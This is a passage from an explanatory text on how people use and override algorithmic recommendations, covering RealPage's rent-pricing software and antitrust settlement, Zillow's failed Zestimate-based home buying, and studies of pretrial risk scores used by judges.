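RealPage earned licence fees and did not lose rent when an apartment stayed empty. The landlord bore the loss if the rent was set too high. By contrast, Freddie Mac bore much of the loss when borrowers its program had accepted defaulted, and Zillow risked its own money when it bought homes at prices based on its estimates. RealPage also designed the override form, employed many of the people who reviewed the reasons for overrides, and certified the other reviewers, so the landlord had little independent advice on when to disagree.

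The government alleges that RealPage had another reason to want high acceptance, because it helped other landlords as well as the one who accepted. A manager who rejects an increase and undercuts the building next door may fill her apartments at the expense of a neighbour who may also be a RealPage client. The company often told landlords that "a rising tide raises all ships", and a vice-president said that if enough of them used the software, they would probably move together instead of against one another. This allegation is the core of the antitrust case, since the law expects competing landlords to set their prices independently.

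### What acceptance rates can and can't measure

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The government also gives two wider measures.

| Final rent compared with the recommendation | Share of rents | Range if the software recommended $2,000 |
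|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% | $1,980 to $2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,950 to $2,050 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,900 to $2,100 |

These figures mean that landlords rejected at least half of RealPage's recommendations but set rents close to more than 85% of them. Neither figure shows how much the software influenced the rents. A RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommended and final rent was a better measure than a count of acceptances. The gap contains more information, but it doesn't show the software's influence either.

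A final rent can match the recommendation even if the manager ignored it. She and the software price the same building in the same market, so they will often arrive at similar rents. Rents also change little from one day to the next. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,015. The manager rejects this, writes her reason and keeps $2,000. Her rent is 0.7% below the recommendation, so RealPage counts the recommendation as accepted under its definition.

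A recommendation can also change the rent considerably without counting as accepted. If a manager who would have charged $1,950 sees a recommendation of $2,100 and settles on $2,030, her price is more than 3% below the recommendation. RealPage would record a rejection, but the tenant would pay $80 a month more than he would have without the software.

An average acceptance rate also hides differences in how managers decide. The rate would be 50% if half of all managers accepted every recommendation and half accepted none, or if every manager weighed each price and agreed half the time. The managers who accepted everything would include some who never looked at the prices, either out of laziness or because auto-accept had already acted. The final rent doesn't show whether a manager weighed the recommendation and agreed with it or simply deferred to it.

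The software still affected rents after a manager rejected its recommendation, because it adjusted each apartment's price based on the length of the lease. Many landlords let it use competitors' upcoming vacancies in this adjustment, and one of the largest allowed this at 98% of its properties. A landlord that overrode every floor-plan price would still have charged some rents that depended on its competitors' private data.

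To measure how much the recommendations influenced rents, a researcher needs to know what managers would have charged without them. RealPage could have asked some managers to write down a rent before seeing the software's. Or it could have changed the recommendations at random, adding $10 to half of them and taking $10 off the others. The average final rents of the two groups would then differ by $20 if managers followed the software completely, and would be the same if they priced independently. A difference of $12 would mean that about 60% of any change in the recommendation reached the tenant.

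### What can be said in RealPage's defence

The complaint contains much of the case for RealPage. Managers could always refuse a price, and by RealPage's definition they did so at least half the time. Landlords chose whether to use auto-accept and could set its limits. If the software did find more profitable rents, discouraging careless overrides benefited the landlords who paid for it.

Landlords may also have had good reason to limit their managers' freedom. A building manager may prefer to cut the rent and fill an apartment quickly, because this saves her work and the lost income is the landlord's. One client told RealPage that referring disputes to managers' superiors stopped the managers from acting on emotion. The car lender's software likewise restricted underwriters whose interests differed from the company's.

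This defence is persuasive where the landlord decided how hard it should be to override a recommendation, but weaker where RealPage decided and then trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients. It doesn't answer the competition claim, because a design that helps every landlord collect higher rents can do so at the tenants' expense.

### The settlement

RealPage and the federal government agreed on terms in November 2025. The Department of Justice published them the next month in a second notice with the same title, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The agreement is not an admission by RealPage, and the parties reached it without a trial or any ruling on fact or law.

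| Practice that the government alleged | Term of the settlement |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each user must set its own limits |
| Managers had to justify every rejection, and advisers could escalate it | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides |
| Advisers pressed clients to accept more | RealPage may not reward clients for accepting prices, or its staff for getting them to |
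| Recommendations never fell below the range of competing rents | Users must be able to let them go as far below the range as above it |
| Revenue protection lowered the target number of leases | The software may not reduce the target, except by rounding |
| The software used other landlords' private data to recommend rents | It may not do so, with narrow exceptions |

The terms address pressure from RealPage, but landlords may still pressure their own staff. A landlord may use the software to record why managers rejected a price, much as banks monitor overrides of credit scores. It may also set its auto-accept limits as wide as it likes. Before, it could leave 3% and 8% in place without thinking about them. Now somebody at the landlord has to choose the numbers, though a busy landlord may enter the old ones.

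The limits on data could also help show whether RealPage's users outperformed the market because of the software's calculations or its access to competitors' private data, a question the company's marketing left open. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases, but it can no longer use their current private data to make a recommendation. If users keep outperforming the market by as much as before, the calculations probably mattered more. A smaller advantage would suggest that the data mattered more, although other terms changed at the same time and would make the comparison less clear.

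A monitor with access to the software's code will check compliance for three years, a period the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, or as few as four if the government decides it is no longer needed. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported that a group favouring tougher enforcement had criticised the deal, while the government told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem. The judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026).

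Several states are still suing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina's claims were continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

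### The renters' money

Renters had brought their own class actions from late 2022, against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* explains that 41 landlords and property managers are paying the money and that the claims against RealPage itself continue, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the case as settled. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided whether the allegations are true.

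About $222 million remains after legal fees and expenses, and the cost of administering the payments must still come out of that. Each renter's share will depend on the rent they paid and on an estimated overcharge of 2% to 13%, which varies by local market. That range overlaps with the 2% to 7% that RealPage advertised, but the overlap doesn't confirm either figure, because RealPage was comparing its clients with their competitors, while an overcharge is the difference between what tenants paid and what they would have paid without the alleged coordination. The overcharge estimates are also used to divide an agreed sum and have not been tested at trial.

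To claim, a person must have paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 at a property licensed to use RealPage's pricing software. The terms are the same however often the property's manager accepted the software's recommendations.

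## Home buying: Zillow's price estimates as cash offers

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, risked its own money on its model's estimates, unlike RealPage, which earned its fees even when a landlord's apartments stood empty. Since 2006 Zillow had published an estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. In February 2021 it began offering some owners that amount in cash for their homes. In November it announced it was closing its home-buying business and writing down the value of the homes it held by as much as $569 million.

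The Zestimate had a good record, but mostly on an easier task than buying houses. According to press reports and a shareholder lawsuit, Zillow's managers also overrode the model's prices, so the losses weren't all due to trusting the model too much.

### From an estimate to an offer

Early Zestimates had a median error of up to 14%, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. That did Zillow little harm, because the estimates attracted visitors to its website and it made its money by selling leads to estate agents. By 2021 it was publishing estimates for nearly 100 million homes. Zillow (2021) said the model used public records, property listings and photographs of the homes.

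In 2018 the company launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes, made light repairs and resold them quickly. People did much of the pricing at first. According to KVIA, an owner filled in a questionnaire, sometimes sent photos, and got an initial offer within several days. Local agents proposed a price, which Zillow compared with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. After Rich Barton, a co-founder, became chief executive in 2019, Zillow cut back both of these checks to make offers faster and at lower cost.

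The February 2021 programme let owners of some homes skip the questionnaire and the wait. Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) reports that Zillow invited the owners of more than 500,000 homes to sell for their Zestimate. Jeremy Wacksman, then Zillow's chief operating officer, said the programme showed the company's confidence in the estimates.

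Zillow still inspected a home after the owner accepted its offer, and could then adjust the price (The Real Deal, 2021). The software made the first offer automatically, just as RealPage's auto-accept handled small rent changes, but the final price was closer to a default that staff could change.

### Accuracy with and without an asking price

In its announcement, Zillow gave a median error of 1.9% for its price estimates of homes already on the market. Bloomberg Businessweek reported a median of 6.9% for homes not on the market. On a $400,000 home, those errors come to $7,600 and $27,600. Half of the errors in each group were larger than that group's median.

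The first figure is so much better partly because a listing includes an asking price, which the owner has usually chosen with an agent who has walked through the house and knows the street. Some of the accuracy Zillow advertised therefore came from agents' judgment. If a home is listed at $410,000 and sells for $400,000, a program that only copied the asking price would be off by just 2.5%. A model could do better still by adjusting for how far below their asking prices local homes usually sell.

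Many people who sell directly to a company do so to avoid listing their home, so the model often has no asking price to use. The 6.9% error is therefore a better guide to the risk Zillow was taking. The error may have been smaller for homes in the programme, since Zillow made these offers on a limited subset and may have chosen homes that were easier to price. The announcement doesn't give a separate figure for them.

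Neither error rate shows whether the model priced homes better than a person. Zillow could have tested this in its early years of buying, when it had an agent's price, the algorithm's price and, later, the resale price for the same homes. Bloomberg Businessweek doesn't report whether the agent's or the algorithm's price was usually closer to the resale price.

### Why owners accept the wrong offers

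A buyer can lose money even if its estimates are right on average, because owners decide which offers to accept. Economists call this adverse selection. An owner may know that the street floods, or that a neighbour has just sold for more than the model predicts. She is likely to accept an offer that is too high, but can list the home instead if the offer is too low.

Suppose Zillow makes offers on 300 homes, each worth $400,000. The model undervalues 100 of them by $20,000, prices 100 correctly and overvalues 100 by $20,000, so its average error is zero. Suppose owners accept 10% of the low offers, 30% of the correct ones and 60% of the high ones.

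| Offer | Offers made | Homes bought | Overpayment per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 10 | −$20,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 60 | $20,000 |

Zillow buys 100 homes, and its average overpayment is

(10 × −$20,000 + 30 × $0 + 60 × $20,000) ÷ 100 = $10,000

If Zillow expected to make $8,000 on a correctly priced home, from fees and a markup after costs, but overpaid by an average of $10,000, it would lose $2,000 per home on average. Buying more homes in the same way would increase the total loss. Inspections help when the owner privately knows about a leaking roof, but they help less when the owner knows something about the street or local demand. Some owners will also accept a low offer to avoid weeks of viewings, so the homes Zillow buys are less skewed toward those it overvalued.

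A published estimate doesn't have this problem, because it isn't an offer to buy. When the model sets cash offers, its accuracy also has to be compared with that of homeowners. Even if it priced homes better than Zillow's own analysts, the company could lose money to owners who knew more about their homes than either did.

A buyer can protect itself by offering less than its model's estimate, but it will then buy fewer homes. The next table uses the same 300 homes and assumes that an owner's chance of accepting rises steadily with the offer, from 5% at $370,000 to 75% at $430,000.

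| Change to every offer | Homes bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 lower | 70 | About $1,400 | $100,000 |
| None | 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $10,000 higher | 140 | About $17,900 | $2.5 million |

If Zillow raises every offer by $10,000, it buys 40% more homes, but its total overpayment becomes two and a half times as large. It pays more for the homes it would have bought anyway, and it was already offering full value or more for most of the extra homes.

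### Today's value and the resale price

The Zestimate estimates what a home would sell for now, but Zillow also had to predict what it could get for the home after repairing it. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's analysis of property records, the median time Zillow took to resell a home rose from about 50 days for homes sold in March 2021 to 84 days by October.

Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today and Zillow expects it to sell for $416,000 in three months. Repairs, interest and selling costs will come to $12,000, so Zillow expects to break even if it pays $404,000. If it pays that and prices stay flat, it sells the home for $400,000 and loses $16,000, even though its estimate of the home's current value was correct.

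Errors in forecasting local prices don't average out over many purchases. If the model misses a damp basement in one house and a new kitchen in another, the two mistakes partly cancel. But if it predicts that local prices will rise by 4% and they don't rise at all, the company overpays for every home it buys there that month. A larger business spreads its fixed costs over more homes, but more of its money also depends on the same forecast. The forecast is most likely to fail when the market changes direction, much as models of car-loan default may have failed when the pandemic began.

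### Falling behind on purchases

Barton had set a goal of $20 billion in revenue within five years, with Zillow buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. He argued that costs would fall as the business grew. In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow bought only 1,856 homes, because prices were rising faster than its models had forecast and owners could get better prices elsewhere.

The shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, much of it quoted from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the head of Zillow Offers told staff the shortfall was "code red", and that managers began Project Ketchup, which employees took as a play on catching up with Opendoor, Zillow's main rival. Zillow changed its system to automatically raise the prices its analysts suggested. One of these increases, the "gross pricing overlay",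 could raise a price by as much as 7%, or $28,000 on a $400,000 home.

The complaint also alleges that Zillow lowered its estimates of repair costs, which it normally subtracted from its final offer, so a lower estimate meant a higher offer. Zillow lowered the estimates partly by paying contractors less, and some refused the work. By July it had a backlog of homes that needed repairs.

Zillow's purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. A manager judged on volume would have looked successful, since overpaying increases purchases immediately and the losses appear only when the homes are resold. Michigan's benefit agency had a similar problem when it counted accusations and recoveries without checking how many accusations were true.

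### A failed forecast or an ignored one?

Zillow blamed the closure on how hard it was to forecast home prices. Barton told employees that Zillow Offers would have to be at least ten times larger to succeed, which would expose the company to billions of dollars in potential losses. The forecasting explanation is plausible, since Zillow's models had already underestimated price rises earlier that year. But when Zillow paused buying about two weeks before announcing the closure, it blamed shortages of labour and supplies.

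Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included current and former employees and competitors, blamed the failure on how Zillow used its tools, not on bad data or faulty code. The complaint likewise alleges that managers systematically overruled the algorithm. No court has tested these allegations at trial, and much of the press reporting relies on unnamed people. But Allen Parker, then Zillow's finance chief, confirmed part of the story on a call with analysts. The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* quotes him as saying that Zillow had decided it "needed to increase our acquisition pace".

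Zillow deferred to its model when it cut back the agents and vetting staff, and again when it offered the Zestimate before anyone had looked at the home. Managers overrode the model when they raised the offers. They had some evidence for doing so, because home prices were rising faster than the model had forecast. But they had no new information about any particular house, and the reported aim was to buy more homes. The low acceptance rate was only weak evidence that the offers had been too low, because a careful buyer should expect most owners to refuse.

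The model's reputation may still have protected the raised prices from challenge, even though the model alone had not set them. According to the Journal, some employees complained that Zillow was overpaying, but the company mostly failed to act on the complaints or assured staff that nothing was wrong with the model.

It's unclear from the timing how much of the loss came from each cause. Zillow attributed $304 million of the write-down to homes it bought in the third quarter, after the increases had begun. But in June it had told investors that its pricing model now reacted more quickly to market trends. A model that had started to follow a rapid rise could have priced homes too high when the market slowed, even without the increases.

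Zillow could separate the causes of its losses by comparing three prices for each home. Suppose the model's price was $400,000, the system raised the offer to $412,000, and the home brought in $390,000 after costs. Of the $22,000 loss, $12,000 came from the increase and $10,000 from the model's price. But if the owner would have refused $400,000, the increase caused the whole loss, because Zillow wouldn't have bought the home without it.

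Even the resale price is an imperfect measure of what a home was worth. KeyBanc analysts found that Zillow was listing two-thirds of the homes they examined for less than it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. Part of that discount reflected Zillow's hurry to sell, because holding homes cost it interest, taxes and insurance, and its loan agreements limited how many it could keep for more than six months.

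### The losses and the shareholders' case

The $569 million was the upper end of Zillow's estimate. The estimate combined the $304 million with losses of $240 million to $265 million that Zillow expected on homes it was due to buy in the fourth quarter. Hagens Berman (2026), the shareholders' law firm, takes these figures from the complaint. The maximum came to about $30,000 a home. Zillow cut a quarter of its workforce, and its share price fell 32% in two days.

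Shareholders sued that month, accusing Zillow of misleading them about why purchases had risen and how accurate its prices were. Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers said it had disclosed the risks of a venture that "simply did not work out", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. A judge let the investors sue as a class in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. The judge had set a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

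On 28 October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle a class action (Stempel, 2026). It did not admit wrongdoing, and a judge still has to approve the settlement. Insurance should cover about $48 million, and Zillow recorded a $165 million charge for the rest (Zillow, 2026). The case was about what the company told investors, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the model or the managers caused the losses on the homes.

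### Rivals that kept people involved

Other companies that bought homes using software kept more human checks. At RedfinNow, specialists reviewed the comparison with similar homes that each offer was based on, and licensed inspectors visited every property. HomeVestors also had people review automated prices and the assumptions behind them. Opendoor said it employed property professionals on its pricing teams. Orchard, which lent against homes instead of buying them to resell, used its automated valuation for about 70% of the process and brought in people for the rest and whenever there were too few similar homes to compare.

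Orchard's approach makes good use of both the model and human judgment, provided the system can detect when its estimate is unreliable. A person can do little to improve the estimate for the tenth identical flat in a building, but may improve it a lot for an unusual farmhouse.

These examples don't prove that human checks saved Zillow's rivals from similar losses, because the companies were describing their own methods and also differed in how much they were willing to pay. Redfin began making more cautious offers in March 2021, shortly before Zillow started raising its own. A fully automated company could have done the same by subtracting a margin from every estimate.

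Zillow still used pricing specialists, and occasionally agents, to resolve conflicting values and find comparable homes. If the Journal's account is right, the system raised prices after the analysts had suggested them, so more analysts at that stage would not have stopped the overpayments. Someone with the authority to block a purchase, even when the company was behind on its target, would have had to review the final offer.

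## Pretrial risk scores: better predictions that judges often did not follow

Zillow's managers overrode its model to buy more homes. American judges have no sales target, but many have also departed from models that researchers found more accurate than the judges themselves.

After an arrest, a judge takes a few minutes to decide what happens to the defendant until his trial. She can release him on a promise to return, require regular check-ins, set money bail (a sum he must put up before he can leave jail) or detain him. She mainly has to predict whether he would miss his court date or be arrested again if released, not judge whether he is guilty.

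Many courts give judges a risk score to help with pretrial decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a survey that found every state used an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for nine risk factors.

### Who will miss court in New York

The best-known evidence that a model can beat bail judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They fitted a model to cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier trees.

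Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

In one simulation, ranking defendants by the model's score could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or let the city jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Choosing either policy, or a mixture of the two, means choosing a risk-score threshold.

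"Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, since New York law told judges to consider only flight risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every other outcome they checked, including violent crime. They calculated that the city could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

Courts see how a defendant behaves only if a judge releases him, so bail data have the same problem of selective labels as loan records. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved it by using differences in release rates among judges who receive cases more or less at random.

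Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The strict judge's 100 extra detentions therefore prevent 30 missed appearances.

Now take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, rank them by the model's score and imagine detaining the riskiest 100. The court already knows what those 100 did. If 50 of them missed court, the other 800 account for only 100 missed appearances:

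strict judge: 120 ÷ 800 = 15%

lenient judge, then model: 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5%

The model matched the strict judge's release rate with 20 fewer missed appearances, and this result doesn't depend on guessing how detained people would have behaved. However, the lenient judge had already detained 100 people before the model was applied. The comparison therefore shows that the model is better at choosing whom else to detain, but not that it could safely have released the people whom even lenient judges detained.

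### What the simulated gains assume

The simulation behind the headline figures re-ranks all defendants, including those whom judges jailed. It has to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on released defendants with similar records. If a judge jailed a man because he said in court that he would leave the state, his record wouldn't show it, and the simulation would underestimate his risk. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much such hidden information might matter and still found large gains, but no test of this kind can rule out the problem entirely.

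The gains also require judges to follow the ranking every time. If judges accept the model's advice to release but override its advice to detain, the mix of released defendants will differ from the one in the simulation. A judge may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as whether a defendant would lose custody of a child. Kleinberg and colleagues examined several such aims, including preventing violent crime and reducing racial inequity, but they could check only those they could measure with the data.

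A later study by Ashesh Rambachan was more guarded, estimating that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* (2024). The true share could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't show whether a model would improve on every judge.

New York's results gave other places a good reason to try such a tool. They couldn't show what judges would do with it.

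### Kentucky changes its bail rules

Kentucky's judges already had access to risk scores when a new law took effect in June 2011. The law required them to consider the scores and recommended that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, evaluated the law in 2018 using more than one million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose somewhat with the extra releases.

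A large change in bail decisions can have little effect on how many people are jailed, because many defendants pay their bail. If judges stop setting money bail for ten people, eight of whom would have paid it the same day, only two more people avoid jail. All ten may be better off, but the change does little for a state that adopted risk scores to reduce its jail population.

Judges' habits also already differed from place to place. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's finding that, before the law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be detained than those in cities or suburbs. Judges still differed when they used the same statewide score. In a brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

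Judges outside Kentucky did this too. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from up to 66% of the pretrial department's recommendations to release defendants.

### Protection from blame

Alex Albright studied the same Kentucky law but asked more narrowly whether a recommendation, such as "do not set money bail", affects judges beyond the prediction it is based on, such as a score of "moderate risk". Kentucky was a good place to separate the two because the method of calculating the scores stayed the same when the recommendations were introduced.

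Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. After June 2011, decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group. Among defendants just below the high-risk line, where the two groups were most alike, the rise was about 40%.

Part of this effect could be due to judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to look. To estimate how often judges had used the scores before the law, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the score changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges seemed to have used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20% or so, the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the high-risk cutoff.

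Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no recorded risk factors. Judges need little help from a score to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Her explanation is that a recommendation shields the judge from blame. If a judge releases a man against advice and he commits a violent crime, the judge alone is responsible for the decision, but if the official tool recommended his release, its designers share the blame. Albright (2024) called this "reputational cover" in an earlier draft.

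The effect on decisions can be large. Suppose a judge considers one unit of harm to be the cost of setting money bail for someone who would have behaved well, and expects ten units of blame if she lets someone go free and he offends. Writing *p* for the chance that he offends, she goes without money bail when

p × 10 < (1 − p) × 1

which means when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the recommendation halves the blame she expects, the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%. She is now willing to release a defendant with a 12% risk, though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

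This calculation does not depend on how accurate the tool is. It would work equally well if the recommendation came from an outdated model, as long as other people accepted it as a reasonable excuse. A study of older sentencing guidelines, which Albright cites, provides some evidence for this. Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at cases where officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that the mistaken recommendations still affected the sentences judges gave.

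Albright didn't measure blame directly, so her results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the law because they read it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since the 2024 draft gave 50% for the cases near the line instead of 30% to 40%. But a judge who already had the score learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so better prediction can't easily explain the change.

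Albright's large effect and Stevenson's small one can both be correct. Albright measured whether judges set money bail between 2011 and 2013, while Stevenson also tracked how many people left jail, and did so over a longer period.

The same incentive can make judges harsher when the tool recommends detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The election had not made defendants riskier, but a judge who feared an attack advertisement had good reason to detain them, whether or not she had come to trust the tool.

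### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for felonies, a policy intended to reduce the number of people in prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined how sentences changed when judges began to receive the scores. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, so judges clearly paid attention to the scores. But the two changes roughly cancelled out, and the study detected no overall fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety.

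A 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. So in both Kentucky and Virginia, a test in the first year would have overestimated how much the tool changed decisions.

Some of the departures in Virginia followed a clear pattern of leniency toward young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may still accept the model's prediction that he is likely to reoffend.

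Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones. Officials who wanted fewer prisoners might accept that trade-off, but the judges who rejected it were not necessarily bad at predicting reoffending.

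Besides age, judges who had the scores considered defendants' gender and race, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Judges sometimes depart from a model because they have a legitimate aim that its designers left out, and sometimes because they are prejudiced.

### When judges depart from the score

Overrides are easier to evaluate at the bail stage, where the law gives judges fewer aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that has used a risk tool since the mid-2000s. Judges there may consider only those facts about a defendant that bear on whether he will miss court or be arrested again.

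For each case, the judge saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation. The tool recommended release, with or without check-ins, in about 84% of cases. The judge also saw information the tool didn't use, such as a description of the charges and, in about a tenth of cases, a warning from a pretrial officer.

A judge can override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second kind of override is a test of prediction. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

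effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare the misconduct under her decisions with the misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. If misconduct was higher under her decisions, her overrides increased it.

Some of those 80% were people she had detained, so the researchers again had to deal with missing outcomes. They used a different method from the New York study, extrapolating from judges who released different shares of the defendants with scores below some cut-off. If judges who released 80% of this group saw 10% of them misbehave, and judges who released 90% saw 11%, a straight line through the two points gives 12% for a judge who released everyone. This estimate accounts for the missing outcomes, provided the line continues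 in the same direction at release rates that few or no judges reach.

On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants with similar scores and records, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information outside the score. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people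 in later cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

These results support Meehl's advice to keep count of how exceptions turn out. Good and bad judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to leave overrides to its best judges would have to pick them by their results. That would take many cases per judge, and even then some would look skilled by luck. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a sample of 62 judges, so the successful tenth is only about six people.

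The estimates also depend heavily on extending the line correctly. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment of judges and assumed only the best or worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They got similar answers with several ways of extending the line and several definitions of misconduct, which makes the result fairly convincing for this city. Every judge in the study had the tool, so the result doesn't show that judges would do better without it.

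### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes what they believed to be the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real court decisions. In Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. In the other cases the judge decided without them, so comparing the two groups could show what the PSA added. The PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour.

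*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang, Imai and others, 2024) compares three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone. The paper counts a decision as correct if it imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have misbehaved, or did not impose it on someone who would have behaved without it.

The random draw makes it possible to compare the first two without knowing how people given cash bail would otherwise have behaved. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group:

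| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of those, misbehaved | 140 | 150 |
| Of those, behaved well | 560 | 570 |

Both groups contain the same number of people who would behave well if released, apart from chance. If judges with the recommendation released ten more of these people, they must have needlessly set cash bail for ten fewer. They also released ten more people who misbehaved, so the total number of mistakes is the same. This follows even though nobody observed what the people given cash bail would have done if released.

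Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the algorithm's recommendation didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Following the recommendation automatically would generally have done worse than the judges did, whether or not they saw it. This second comparison is less exact because some people for whom judges set cash bail would have been released under the recommendation, and the researchers could only work out a range of possible results for those cases.

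*Man and machine* reports that judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time. As with rents, this doesn't show that the recommendations influenced them, because they might have made the same decisions anyway. The trial's comparison with judges who had no recommendation is much better evidence, and it suggests that the tool changed little.

### How both results can be right

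Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm did worse than judges. The studies involved different judges, decisions and tools. The first was about release and the second about cash bail. The mid-Atlantic city in the first study had built its tool from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas the designers of the PSA, the tool in the second, derived its weights from a dataset of 750,000 observations for use in many places.

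The studies also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants as the judge did, which tests only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, so an algorithm that ranked defendants well could still do worse than judges if its threshold was badly chosen. In the following invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released.

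| | Released | Released and misbehaved | Detained needlessly | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 60 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

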